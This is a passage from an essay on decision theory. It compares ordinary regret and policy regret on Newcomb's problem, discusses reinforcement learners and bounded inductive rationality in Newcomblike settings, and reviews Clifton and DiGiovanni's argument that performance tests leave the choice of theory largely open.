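To calculate *ordinary regret*, we take the moves that the environment made, find the single choice that would have earned the most against them, and subtract what the learner earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this is a poor measure when the environment reacts to what the learner does. They define *policy regret*, which compares her earnings with what she would have earned by making the same choice in every round, with the environment reacting to that choice all along. If r(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) is the payoff in round *t* after the choices *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, the two measures are as follows:

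- Ordinary regret: the largest total, for any choice *a*, of r(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*), minus the total of r(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)
- Policy regret: the largest total, for any choice *a*, of r(*a*, …, *a*), minus the total of r(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

The following figures are averages per round for Newcomb's problem with the 90% accurate predictor:

| | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
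| Always takes one box | $900,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always takes both boxes | $101,000 | $0 | $799,000 |

The one-boxer has an ordinary regret of $1,000 because two-boxing would have earned her $901,000 from the same boxes. The two-boxer has a policy regret of $799,000 because a steady one-boxer earns $900,000. The two measures reproduce Chloe's and Erica's verdicts.

Arora and colleagues defined policy regret for environments that react to *past* play, so applying it to Newcomb's predictor extends the definition. Suppose a predictor assumes that a player will repeat her last choice. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 now and costs her $1,000,000 in the next round. Her choices cause later forecasts, so even a CDT agent who wants the largest total takes one box until the final round, and policy regret is an acceptable measure of her play under all three theories. But Newcomb's predictor has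 already made its forecast for the current round and may ignore earlier rounds. If we let its forecasts change with the player's choices, we use a supposition rule that a causal theorist rejects. An FDT agent will also reject that rule if the predictor bases its forecasts on eye colour.

Ordinary regret can be lower for someone who loses money every day than for someone who never loses any, which is a defect whichever side one takes on Newcomb's problem. Suppose Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller is a perfect predictor and repeats her offer every day. Dan always declines, so both his boxes are always full. With the contents unchanged, buying the same box every day would have gained him $2 a day, so his ordinary regret is $2 a day. Ann alternates between the boxes and always gets an empty one, losing $1 a day. With the contents unchanged, either box would have been full half the time, so buying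 the same one every day would have gained her an average of 50 cents a day. Her ordinary regret is therefore only $1.50 a day.

| | Average per day | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, who declines | $0 | $2.00 | $0 |
| Ann, who alternates | −$1 | $1.50 | $1 |

Ordinary regret ranks Ann, who loses money every day, above Dan, who never loses any. A causal theorist can explain that Dan passed up more. But few people would keep using regret to identify who does well after seeing this result.

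### What learners settle on

A learner who improves by trial and error doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals, so we might hope to find out from experience which choice wins. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate each action's reward from experience and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. The environment can depend on the agent's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each action. The paper proves that such an agent can settle on a strategy only if the strategy is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is at least as good as any other once the environment has adapted to that strategy.

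In a Newcomb problem where the predictor knows the agent's strategy but can't foresee its individual choices, the opaque box is, for any given strategy, equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more under every strategy, so only steady two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that settles on a strategy in this environment therefore settles on two-boxing and earns little. Bell and colleagues also show that in some environments the learner normally can't settle on any strategy.

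This seems to contradict Oesterheld's proof that an agent who does whatever has earned the most on average ends up following EDT. But what the learner ends up doing depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose a learner nearly always takes both boxes but occasionally, at random, takes only one. If the predictor foresees these trials, the learner finds the million and starts taking one box. If the predictor knows only the learner's habits, the learner finds an empty box and goes back to taking both. The learner follows the average rewards in either case, and in the second case EDT also recommends two-boxing to an agent that knows its own strategy, because its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. So the experiment doesn't favour CDT over EDT when the learner two-boxes, and a causal theorist will not accept it as favouring EDT when the learner one-boxes.

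*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, proposes a standard for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also consider rival hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions.

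This standard doesn't require us to say what a choice would have earned in a round where the agent did something else. In the repeated version of the seller's offer, the claim that buying the first box gains $2 proves false whenever the agent tries it, while the claim that declining loses nothing always proves true. An agent that meets the standard therefore can't keep losing money as Ann does. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees individual choices, the claim that taking one box earns $900,000 also holds on average, so the agent can't settle for the two-boxer's $101,000.

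This standard comes close to what people seem to mean by a theory that wins, and we can apply it without a diagram of what depends on what. But a hypothesis passes or fails according to the rewards in the rounds where the agent followed it. A causal theorist will object, as she does to the observed average, that the boxes in those rounds differed from the boxes in the others. The standard also applies only in the long run, so an agent can meet it and still choose badly for any finite number of rounds.

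### How much these tests leave open

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) take this last point much further in *Winning isn't enough*. They are responding to a feeling among their colleagues in AI safety that we can choose between decision theories, and between ways of forming beliefs, by picking whichever performs best. They argue that any precise account of good performance either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or measures something other than what we ultimately care about.

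A dominated strategy, in the sense used here, is one that is certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Dutch book arguments are supposed to show that an agent who avoids such strategies behaves *as if* she had precise probabilities and maximised expected utility. But almost any probabilities will do, including ones she would find absurd, and she doesn't have to reason with precise probabilities at all. She could use a range of them, rule out any plan that is worse than some alternative by every probability in the range, and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as caution or respect for people's rights. She would still avoid sure losses.

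Long-run guarantees leave just as much open. Many show that an agent's average regret shrinks towards zero if she keeps using whatever has worked. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this assumes she can recover from any mistake and try again, whereas some of the choices they care about can't be repeated. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result about policy regret. If the environment has unlimited memory, a learner who sees only the payoffs of her own choices can't guarantee that her average policy regret will shrink to zero, because one bad first move might lower her payoffs forever.

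Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we should expect a long record of success to continue only if we have some reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work. A good record of judging people's characters, for example, is little evidence that someone will pick stocks well. They think such reasons eventually rest on principles that we accept for their own sake, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, because appealing to the past success of those principles would be circular.

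One reader objected that nobody believes avoiding dominated strategies is enough to settle what to do, and that the essay quoted no one who does. The authors answered that arguments from sure loss are common, but agreed that they should have cited some. The complaint is fair, since Oesterheld and Conitzer, for instance, use a sure loss only to argue against orthodox CDT. But the essay's argument still applies to anyone who hopes that such tests will pick out a single theory.

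Another reader objected that a dominated choice can win if being disposed to make it prevents the bad situation from arising, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. This objection resembles Soares's argument about Death in Damascus, and a causal theorist can give the same reply.

A third reader asked whether an agent with a range of probabilities could still accept a sure loss if she made a new plan every morning, and one of the authors confirmed that she could. To avoid this, she also has to rule out any plan that looks dominated from some fixed earlier point of view. Like the buyer on Tuesday, she has to work out why a point of view she no longer holds should limit what she does now.
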